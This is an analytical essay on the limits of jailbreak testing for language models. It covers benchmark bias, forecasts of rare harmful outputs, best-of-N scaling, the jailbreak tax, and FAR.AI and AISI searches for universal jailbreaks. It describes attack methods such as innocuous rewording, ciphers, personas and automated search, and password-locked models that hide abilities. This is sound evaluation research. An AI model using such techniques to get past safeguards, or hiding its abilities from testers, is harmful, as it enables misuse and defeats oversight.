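People who build evaluation sets usually want clearly harmful requests, so that everyone can agree the model should refuse them. For the MLCommons benchmark, two reviewers chose the final requests from a shortlist and gave priority to short, direct ones with a clear hazardous objective. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also filters out harmless-sounding requests like the one that worked on Fable 5.

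Golchin and Wetter measured how much difference the alarming language makes. They rewrote requests from three well-known sets to remove the obvious warning words but keep the harmful aim, then sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The average success rate rose from 10.55% to 79.10% on HarmBench and from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench. The second figure in each pair is based on a stricter standard, which counted an answer only if it was practical as well as unsafe.

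The same language model rewrote the requests and judged the answers, so the exact figures may be inaccurate. But the rise is so large and consistent across the ten models that judging errors are unlikely to explain most of it. The original test sets seem to largely measure whether a model recognises alarming words. The ten models don't include Fable 5 or any model with its classifiers.

Adding innocent-looking requests to test sets would help, but testers would have to decide what the right response is. A request to repair code would fit among the harmless requests in a set like Scale AI's Fortress, where a model would score better for complying. To count the same answer as a failure, the tester would need to know that the code contained a flaw the model shouldn't reveal, and the developer would need a policy against revealing it.

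A test set can also overstate a jailbreak's success if it counts mild requests as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten test requests about political activities that an earlier study had labelled as violations of OpenAI's rules. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category. If most of the requests were acceptable or nearly so, that figure is weak evidence that anyone got past a safeguard.

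### Adding the prompt after the discovery

Adding a newly discovered jailbreak to the test set is worthwhile because it shows whether a later update brings the problem back. But the new entry tests only that prompt. The developer already knows the text and may have trained the model or a classifier to recognise it, so a pass is almost certain. That pass gives little information about a version with a few words changed, and none about jailbreaks nobody has found yet.

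Detectors can be much less accurate on new prompts than on known ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten models that developers use to detect dangerous requests. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 85.3% of the full test set but on only 33.8% of the prompts that did not come from public datasets. The study suggests that the model had adapted to the public prompts, or had possibly seen them in training. The new prompts may also have been harder. In either case, the 85.3% score would mislead a company that wanted to know how well the detector would handle new attacks.

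Keeping the prompts secret slows this process. Maple and colleagues withhold the transformed prompts and the exact attacks in the MLCommons benchmark, partly so that developers can't train their models to pass it. Secrecy keeps the score a fair estimate of the average, but it doesn't widen the range of wordings tested.

### Would larger sets solve the problem?

Larger test sets find more jailbreaks. If a fraction p of the prompts in the testers' source work as jailbreaks, a set needs about 3/p prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one. A set of 1,000 will therefore usually catch a weakness that affects one prompt in 300, and a set of 100,000 will usually catch one that affects one in 30,000. The fixed attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 17 times in 46,956 attempts. A tester who had run only 1,000 of those attempts, chosen at random, would have had about a 70% chance of missing all 17 successes.

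A larger test set helps most with jailbreaks that many different prompts can trigger. The bakery assistant that gives away the lemon tart recipe in response to almost any question about allergies would quickly fail a large test, even though only one recipe is at risk. Large sets also catch old jailbreaks that a new model has become vulnerable to again, and the crude attempts that unskilled users are most likely to make. These findings matter for a public service with millions of users.

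For jailbreaks that are narrow in the input, every tenfold drop in the number of working prompts requires a test set ten times as large. If only one prompt in a space of 100 million works, a tester would have to try 95 million different prompts for a 95% chance of finding it.

Collecting more prompts from the same source also doesn't change which prompts that source tends to produce. If the writers are told to produce clearly harmful requests, D(x) is practically zero for a polite request to fix some code, and a million prompts are hardly more likely to include it than a thousand. The larger set narrows the margin of error around A, but A still does not measure the jailbreak.

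To find such a prompt, testers need a different source of prompts, such as skilled people or adaptive programs that search for weaknesses and follow up near misses. This search can also fail, and Nasr and colleagues warn that no empirical test can prove a defence robust. But one successful prompt is enough to show that a harmful behaviour is possible, though not how often it occurs. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as a type of "existence proof".

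## Can the risk from untested prompts be estimated?

Researchers can estimate the risk from untested prompts only if those prompts behave like the tested ones. Statistical methods can then predict how often a model will fail on a much larger number of similar prompts, but they cannot predict a jailbreak when no similar prompt comes close to working, as with the limerick that jailbreaks the bakery assistant. Testers can also measure how much harm the model could do if a jailbreak worked perfectly, regardless of how often that would happen.

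### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three treats all refusals alike, but one refused prompt might get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and another once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences to predict failures that had not yet happened.

They call the chance that a prompt gets the harmful answer its elicitation probability, p. Testers can estimate it by sending the prompt many times or, more cheaply, by computing the probability that the model gives to one particular answer. The forecast then takes four steps:

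1. Convert each prompt's p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores. For each score, work out S(ψ), the share of prompts that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that the top end of many distributions follows such a line.
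4. Extend the line. The best of n prompts should lie roughly where S = 1/n, which gives a score of Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting back gives p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

The straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds the same amount to the best score. This is equivalent to multiplying −log p by a constant factor. Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts, of which the top 1% have a p of at least 0.01% and the best has a p of 0.1%. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3 as the number of prompts rises from 100 to 1,000, a factor of three quarters. If the trend continues, the forecast is:

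| Prompts | −log₁₀ p for the best prompt | Chance that it gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see only refusals. The forecast still shows the risk growing with use. The chance of at least one harmful answer, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), can be high even when each p is low.

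Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this on Claude models from 2024. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the best score among 10,000 to 90,000. On average, the forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250.

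The forecast errors varied widely around the average. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of over 1,000 on average. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look safer than it is. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

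Most of these results are about the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but not quite what an attacker wants. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. The method's predictions were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and it correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

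The forecasts can also help testers decide how to search. When the researchers used them to choose between a few prompts from an expensive model and many from a cheap one, the choice was right 63% of the time. Always choosing the option that was better more often would have been right 54% of the time. The forecasts' accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

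The forecast depends on the tested and untested prompts coming from the same source, and on the top scores rising smoothly. An isolated working prompt breaks the second condition. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 always works and resembles none of the others. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it. If it does, the ten highest scores are unaffected, so the forecast for 100,000 prompts stays at 2.1%, although the true figure is 100%.

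Attackers break the first condition whenever they adapt. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they say that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. They suggest running the forecasts continuously on live traffic, which would at least include attackers' actual prompts. But a forecast made from requests to "review the code for security issues" would still be of little use for predicting responses to "fix this code".

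### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

In an earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to measure very small probabilities directly, a problem they call low-probability estimation. A tester has a model, a precisely defined source of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, and wants to estimate the probability that the output has the property, when such outputs are too rare to find by sampling. In the notation used earlier for test sets, this probability is the average A = Σ D(x) · s(x).

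Wu and Hilton worked with tiny models of one, two and four layers. They asked how often random strings of text would make a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) the model's top prediction. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

One family of methods, importance sampling, looks for inputs that produce the rare output and then samples from a new source, q, that favours them. To correct for this, each success x is weighted by D(x)/q(x), where D is the original source. If q produces each such input 10,000 times as often as D does, each success counts as 1/10,000 of a success, so a 1% success rate under q means a rate of one in a million under D.

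The other family, activation extrapolation, can estimate the risk without an input that produces the rare output. It uses the model's activations, the numbers computed on the way to an answer, to estimate how often they would fall in the region that produces that output. The better of the two versions splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

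Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both families beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling relies on a search for working inputs, and it will probably return zero if they are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that scrambles its input using a standard cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A method that avoids the search could therefore be useful for narrow jailbreaks, where the search often fails.

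Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, took up this idea, again on small models. They found that importance sampling estimates often did fall to zero for the rarest outputs. They also criticised Wu and Hilton for handling zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer would not know those probabilities, since the method is supposed to find them.

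Parulekar and Liu's method breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. Nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance give a combined chance of one in a billion. At every step, the method keeps the activations that have come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and raises the threshold. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the splitting method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the splitting method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer that bias.

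Predicting one token in a four-layer model is much simpler than getting a large commercial model to write a working exploit. The activation methods also assume that untested inputs affect the model's internals in much the same way as tested ones, but an isolated jailbreak might work through a mechanism that no sampled input triggers. Even a perfect estimate would only give A, which doesn't limit what an attacker with a working prompt can do.

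### Repeating a request with small changes

Some attackers take a refused request, make many versions of it with small random changes, and send them until one gets through. Researchers call this best-of-N jailbreaking, where N is the number of versions.

Earlier studies reported that success follows a power law in the number of attempts, N. This can be written as the share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts falling in proportion to N^(−ν), where ν is fixed. If ν were 0.5, every hundredfold increase in attempts would cut that share to a tenth. A tester could then measure ν over 100 attempts and calculate the share for 10,000.

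Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed exponent and proposes a model borrowed from the physics of glass, in which particles sit in traps and escape by random jolts. The chance that one altered version of a request succeeds is

p = min(1, e^(−α − η/T))

Here α is a barrier that depends on the request, η is a random extra barrier that depends on the alteration, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Averaging over alterations gives each request b its own success rate, p_b. If the attacker takes one answer from each altered version, the share of requests for which all N attempts fail is the average of (1 − p_b)ᴺ over all requests.

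The shape of this curve depends on how many requests are extremely resistant. In the trap model, −log p_b roughly follows a bell curve, so very resistant requests are rarer than a power law would require, and the number of survivors falls faster as the number of attempts, N, grows. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. A tester who measured the exponent early and assumed it was fixed would overestimate how many requests survive a long attack.

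Biroli fitted the trap model to 100 alterations of each request and compared its predictions with a separate run of 10,000. On two small Qwen models, the predicted share of survivors was typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the true share. The best alternative formula was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to a much steeper, exponential fall. Biroli traces this to the size of the test set. Once every request except the hardest has almost certainly fallen, the curve for a set of P requests is simply

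share surviving ≈ (1 − p_min)ᴺ / P

where p_min is the success rate of the hardest request. If p_min is 1%, another 100 attempts cut the remaining share to 37% of its value, and another 1,000 cut it to 0.004%. The model hasn't suddenly become weaker; the tester has run out of harder requests. Consistent with this, when Biroli drew random subsets of the requests, the steep fall came later in the larger ones.

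With 400 requests from AdvBench, the fall began after only about 100 attempts on one Qwen model. Golchin and Wetter found many near-copies in AdvBench, so these requests were also less varied than 400 distinct ones would be.

The estimate also depends on which automated judge labels answers as harmful. In a human audit, only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter one. Under the stricter judge, the steep fall in the fitted model starts at about 20,000 attempts. Biroli's predictions about the shape of the curve held under both judges, but the absolute success rates are not rates of real harm.

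The trap model covers open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the alterations were random noise added inside these models, which ordinary users of a commercial service cannot add, though a check with random character changes gave the same structure. Biroli excludes attacks that learn from earlier answers. Under the stricter standards, no attempt succeeded on up to 43 of the 400 requests. The data give only a minimum for these requests' barriers, so estimates above that minimum depend on an assumed bell curve.

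A narrow jailbreak is rarely a random alteration of a refused request. Randomly swapping characters in "review the code for security issues" would almost never turn it into "fix this code". A tester could therefore measure the first request's survival curve perfectly without learning anything about the second.

### Reporting the spread across settings

In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, the study that ran one technique in 36 settings, Maple and colleagues propose two measures to report alongside the success rate:

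Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

Union Coverage = requests unlocked by at least one setting / all requests

The first measure is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only a few work. If just one of 36 settings worked at all, it would be 35/36, or 0.97. It therefore gives a rough indication of how narrow a technique is in its input. The second measure shows how many requests an attacker could unlock by trying every setting. The technique teaches the model a simple letter code through examples and then sends a harmful request in that code. On 100 requests, the results were:

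| Model | Best setting | Mean of 36 settings | Variant Sensitivity Measure | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

A developer who saw only the 81% for Mistral 7B might conclude that 19 of the 100 requests were safe from this technique, but none were. Another technique, in which a helper model rewrites the request, showed a similar gap. Its best setting unlocked 69% of requests on Mistral 7B, but using all three of its templates unlocked 88%.

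Union Coverage partly measures the effect of repeated attempts, since trying 36 settings means trying each request 36 times. If every setting had an independent 15.9% chance of unlocking each request, the 36 together would unlock 99.8% of requests. The 100% for Mistral 7B is therefore weak evidence that different settings unlock different requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation predicts 63 unlocked requests, but only 43 were observed, which suggests that the successes were concentrated on the same vulnerable requests. Repeating the best setting 36 times would separate the effect of varying the settings from that of repeated attempts.

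The best setting on Mistral 7B leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request reaches the model in plain English. The six settings that do this unlocked 95 of the 100 requests, and the 30 that encoded the text added only five more. The headline result is probably due more to Mistral 7B's weak safeguards than to the code.

Both measures depend on which settings the tester includes. Adding 36 useless ones would raise the Variant Sensitivity Measure for Mistral 7B from 0.80 to 0.90 without changing the model. Union Coverage can only rise as testers add settings, so it gives only a minimum for what attackers can unlock. Neither measure counts working prompts that fall outside the tested techniques.

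### Testing with the safeguards off

Forecasts can miss an isolated prompt, so developers also need a limit on what a jailbreak could achieve, however rare the working prompt is. They can get one by testing a version of the model without refusal training, often called a helpful-only model, with the classifiers off. If this version's best performance on a harmful task is C, a jailbreak of the released model should not do better than C.

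A jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards but doesn't add to its abilities. If the bakery assistant had never learned the lemon tart recipe, no limerick could extract it. The limit holds as long as both versions have the same underlying abilities and the tester has at least the time, attempts and tools that an attacker would have. Attackers may also have knowledge the model lacks, so the test should include skilled users.

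The cap is most useful when it is low. If the unrestricted model cannot help with a dangerous task, the developer doesn't need to know whether one prompt in a thousand or one in a trillion gets past the safeguards for that task. The cap is high for Fable 5. Tests of Mythos 5, its less guarded counterpart, give a rough idea of what a complete jailbreak could unlock, but they don't show how much of that the Amazon researchers' request unlocked.

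Outsiders can rarely check a developer's cap, because they don't have the unrestricted model. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, ask developers to give researchers access to such models.

### When the measured cap is too low

Researchers call drawing out a model's best performance elicitation, and testers can only measure what they manage to elicit. If their prompts or tools are poor, the measured cap will be lower than the real one, and a later jailbreak could exceed it. Untested prompts therefore make the cap uncertain too.

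Password-locked models are an example of this problem. Researchers train them to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a secret password, then check whether testers can bring out the ability without it. Besides prompting, testers can try fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the task. The model would seem weak on ordinary questions, but a prompt that happened to contain the password would reveal its full strength at once, just as an isolated jailbreak would.

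Weak elicitation also happens without deliberate hiding. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested five Claude models on science questions, mostly in biology. With their standard set-up, Opus 4.6 scored well below the results Anthropic had published for it, so they tested it again with its reasoning set to maximum effort. All four researchers work at Anthropic, and if they could underestimate one of its models with a standard set-up, outside testers could easily do the same.

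The way of asking also mattered. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or telling the model to criticise its first answer. None was best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks they studied, so a tester who used only one would often have missed the model's best performance.

### The jailbreak tax

An attacker may also get less than the cap, because the jailbreak itself can make the model's answers worse. A model that has to decode a cipher or play an elaborate role while it works on a problem may make mistakes that it wouldn't otherwise make. Nikolić and colleagues call the loss the jailbreak tax:

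tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The researchers used mathematics and biology questions with known answers because the quality of real weapons instructions is difficult to judge. They made models refuse these harmless questions, for example through training, and then applied eight kinds of jailbreak. They measured accuracy only over the attempts in which the jailbreak got an answer, so that refusals didn't affect the result.

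Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy far more than others. A mid-sized Llama model normally answered 94% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. One jailbreak, in which another model rewrites the prompt, cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced it by almost nothing. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost, so a technique that nearly always gets an answer may get mostly wrong ones. Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

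Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken. Across 28 jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under an automated attack that adds machine-generated text before the question. The same attack got past the classifiers on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts, depending on the model.

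The two studies may disagree because they used different jailbreaks as well as different models. In the later study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks hid the request in a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. That kind of performance loss should shrink as models improve. The largest losses in the earlier study came from rewriting the prompt, which adds context that may mislead a strong model as easily as a weak one.

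Jailbreaks still reduce models' performance on difficult work. In the later study, the loss across all models was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer task, in which the model acts over many steps, the average loss was 40% even for a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6. This matters for hacking, which often requires many steps, but the task was in biology and the test used only some of the jailbreaks. Both studies also rely on the assumption that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

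Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe. The advice is credible partly because it goes against Anthropic's interest, since a large tax would make jailbreaks of its models look less dangerous. It applies especially to narrow jailbreaks that depend on a small change of wording, because the tax tended to rise with the amount of text that a jailbreak added. "Fix this code" adds almost none, so it probably reduced Fable 5's performance little or not at all, although it asked for a repair and the researchers had to do further work by hand.

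## What does it show when testers find no jailbreak?

A test that finds no jailbreak is evidence of security only if it would probably have found one that existed. Suppose a tester is 95% sure beforehand that a model has a universal jailbreak somewhere. If the test had an 80% chance of missing it, a clean result lowers that confidence only to 94%. If the chance of missing it was 10%, the confidence falls to 66%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what the testers tried.

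In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks in the leading models of four companies and found none in Claude Fable 5.

### What FAR.AI tried

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly by adapting techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for instance by presenting it as the missing part of a document. The rest are 21 additions (such as a persona or a false claim of authority), 17 ways of transforming the content (such as encoding it) and six scripted follow-up messages.

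A finished attack, or variant, combines one core strategy with any number of additions, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up. This allows more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers tested 1,500 of them. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer built the other 500 by hand.

They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of the five domains. Half ask for dangerous technical content without stating a purpose, and the other half make the harmful aim obvious. Running every variant on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers screened the variants in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

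1. They tried each variant on eight of the domain's requests and kept it if at least four succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 12.
3. They ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests and counted a variant as universal if it succeeded on at least 54, or 75%.

The first stage alone took 60,000 attempts per model. It should rarely lose a strong jailbreak, since a variant with an 80% success rate has about a 99% chance of getting through. The results were:

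| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 hand-made variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

In biology, ten hand-made variants jailbroke a seventh model, Grok 4.3, and none jailbroke its successor, Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

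The method found universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, so faulty tools probably don't explain the zeros. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and the researchers ran Fable 5 and Sol at a medium reasoning level in the first stage but the other models at a high one. This put Fable 5 and Sol at a slight disadvantage. The study is good evidence that someone who combines well-known techniques will find Fable 5 much harder to jailbreak than Grok 4.5.

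The hand-made variants strengthen the clean result less than their success elsewhere might suggest. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of them were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But both kinds of variant tended to succeed and fail against the same models in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited known weak points more effectively but did not uncover new kinds of weakness.

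### Turning zero findings into a price

Timm and colleagues also estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost an attacker an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For models where they found none, they calculate a lower bound on the cost.

They imagine an attacker who takes variants in random order and tries each on eight requests. The attacker drops a variant unless at least half of the requests succeed, runs the survivors on 103 requests to confirm the 75% rate, and stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is

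cost = c × m × (N / W) × r

c is the average price of one attempt, m is the average number of attempts per variant, and N is the number of variants in the test. W is the sum of each variant's chance of passing both checks, so it is roughly the number of universal jailbreaks in the pool. The last factor, r, raises the cost when the successful variants are near-copies of each other, because the attacker then has fewer distinct ideas to find.

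If no variant works, W is zero and the estimated cost is infinite. Timm and colleagues therefore replace W with −ln(0.05), or about 3, as in the rule of three. With 1,000 random variants, N/W is about 334, so an attacker would have to try at least 334 variants on average. The published lower bound is $14,200 in every domain for both Fable 5 and Sol.

Timm and colleagues describe this as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. But the formula gives an average, so some attackers will spend less. If one variant in 334 is universal, one attacker in ten will find a universal variant within 35 tries, at about a tenth of the average cost.

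The bound is also weak evidence about Fable 5 in particular. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 bound in biology, the only domain where neither had a universal jailbreak, and the figure stays the same if the attacker skips the eight-request check. Under the formula, the bound should vary with the price of each model's answers, and the check should lower it by a factor of up to 13 when few variants pass. The identical figures look like a ceiling applied whenever testers found no universal jailbreak, so they don't show that Fable 5 and Sol are equally secure.

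The bound is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and can send thousands of dangerous requests without losing the account. A real attacker who had to build the tools and replace banned accounts would pay more. But the imagined attacker neither adapts nor copies published jailbreaks, and doing either could make the search far cheaper.

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many variants and requests would have cost too much. They note that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Leaving them out therefore matters most for models in which the tests found no jailbreak.

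Even for fixed attacks, the sample can't rule out that up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations are universal jailbreaks, by the rule of three. The 75% bar is also stricter than it looks, because the automated judge missed about 24% of true jailbreaks when checked against human labels. If it missed the same share for every variant, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the bar.

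### What the screening discards

The study cannot detect narrow jailbreaks. A variant that works on only one cyber request succeeds on at most one of the eight requests in the first stage, so the researchers drop it. A variant that worked on all six technical requests about malware and nothing else would succeed on 6 of 72 requests, or 8%. It could not count as universal, even though an attacker might only want help with malware.

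As a check, Timm and colleagues sent every request to each model ten times without any jailbreak. Sol gave a harmful answer to one of the technical cyber requests at least once. Its count of universal jailbreaks is still correctly zero, because Sol gave that answer without one.

Like the MLCommons benchmark, the study has no requests such as "fix this code", because the researchers removed technical requests that could pass for legitimate work. When the requests were sent without jailbreaks, Anthropic's filters blocked all of them before Fable 5 could answer. The study therefore tests whether jailbreaks can get blatantly dangerous requests past the safeguards, but not how the safeguards handle requests that look innocent from the start.

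Counting successes separately for each request gives very different results for the same model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which covers the same 7,826 requests as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface*, reports 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5. Five judge models from different companies checked each apparent success, and at least four had to agree. Adaptive search was again the strongest attack, working on 5.0% of requests.

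Both results can be true of Fable 5. An attack that writes a new prompt for each request can succeed on one request in twenty without producing a prompt that works on most requests. The two studies also cover different harms, and the 5.0% includes categories such as misinformation, so it doesn't mean the attack succeeds on one weapons request in twenty.

The same study later tested Fable 5.1, the September successor, with two of its four families of attack. The stronger one worked on 8.8% of requests, and the two together produced 1,282 confirmed harmful answers. A clean result for one version of a model may therefore not carry over to the next, even from the same developer.

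Developers have a reason to focus on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the model's performance suffers and the attacker's cost rises exponentially.

How fast the required effort rises with the number of steps depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success. An attacker who can keep retrying each step needs about 100 attempts in total, and that number grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the first failure ends the attack, for example because OpenAI bans the account, the chance of completing all 50 steps is about one in a quadrillion. OpenAI's argument is therefore much stronger if the company catches attackers quickly.

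The argument also assumes that each step needs a different jailbreak. Someone who wants to search a thousand files for flaws makes the same kind of request a thousand times, and a wording that works on one file may well work on the next. A narrow jailbreak could therefore be enough for a long task.

### Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI's clean result for Sol seems to conflict with what the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found. OpenAI reports that AISI tested Sol's safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in each, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its full abilities on public hacking benchmarks.

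AISI lists no report on these tests among its blog posts, so the details come from OpenAI. The basic finding is credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's weaknesses, but OpenAI doesn't give the prompts or say how often AISI's jailbreaks succeeded.

The two tests differed in almost every respect:

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Week of 13 July, after Sol's release | Several rounds, before its release on 9 July |
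| Access | The same service that paying developers use | The safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier results |
| Method | 1,500 fixed variants | Repeated rounds, with OpenAI improving the safeguards in response |
| Tasks | Single requests in five domains, some with a scripted follow-up | Cyber requests, including long tasks with many steps |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | Some in every round |

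The inside information gave AISI a large advantage. A tester who can see which classifier blocked a prompt, and read the monitor's reasons, knows what to change next. Real attackers see only a refusal, so they would probably need more than a few hours, but they may have months.

The testers may not mean the same thing by "universal" either. AISI's Xander Davies describes universal jailbreaks as ones that let users carry out harmful processes requiring many interactions with a model, and in *State of Jailbreaks* he contrasts them with one-off toxic remarks. FAR.AI measures single requests. A jailbreak could meet one standard but not the other, for instance if it worked throughout a long hacking task but failed on questions about malware.

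The safeguards had also changed between AISI's attacks and FAR.AI's. OpenAI says that by the time FAR.AI began, it had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported. For all these reasons, the findings do not contradict each other.

FAR.AI may have found no universal jailbreaks because the repairs had removed them, or because some remained and 1,500 fixed variants were not enough to find them. AISI told OpenAI that further testing would probably turn up similar jailbreaks, which favours the second explanation. Running FAR.AI's variants on one of the earlier configurations would help to settle the question. If none of them worked there either, even though AISI broke the same safeguards within hours, the clean result in July would be very weak evidence that the safeguards could stop skilled attackers.

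Results for GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor, show a similar pattern. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that worked on the malicious cyber requests in its test. AISI could not verify OpenAI's final fix, and FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak in the same model. With two such pairs of results, it would be unwise to treat a clean result from fixed variants as a sign that expert testers would also fail.

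Even a large search can miss jailbreaks. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on Nvidia's A100 chips, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of software security tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% without the jailbreak. The jailbroken model solved 10.0% with the early safeguards on and none after further fixes. The final result shows that OpenAI stopped this one attack, but it provides little evidence about attacks the search didn't find.

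Four private firms also tested the safeguards for more than a month from 3 June, with similar inside access. OpenAI says it fixed everything the firms found before the release. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round, which suggests that skill and a different approach matter at least as much as the number of hours spent testing.

By the time of Davies's talk in December 2025, AISI had broken every system it had tested, but the time it needed had risen over six months from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Davies attributes the increase to engineering work on safeguards, since more capable models were hardly more resistant. Testers therefore tell readers more when they report how long a skilled team searched, and with what access, than when they report only whether the team succeeded.

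Automation may shorten that time. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It is one of the adaptive methods that Timm and colleagues left for later versions of their test.

Both tests of Sol also predate the updated version that OpenAI released in August with the same set of safeguards, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. The July results are probably a reasonable guide to the newer version, but a retrained model can respond differently to the same prompt even when the filters around it stay the same.

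### Lessons from software that must not fail

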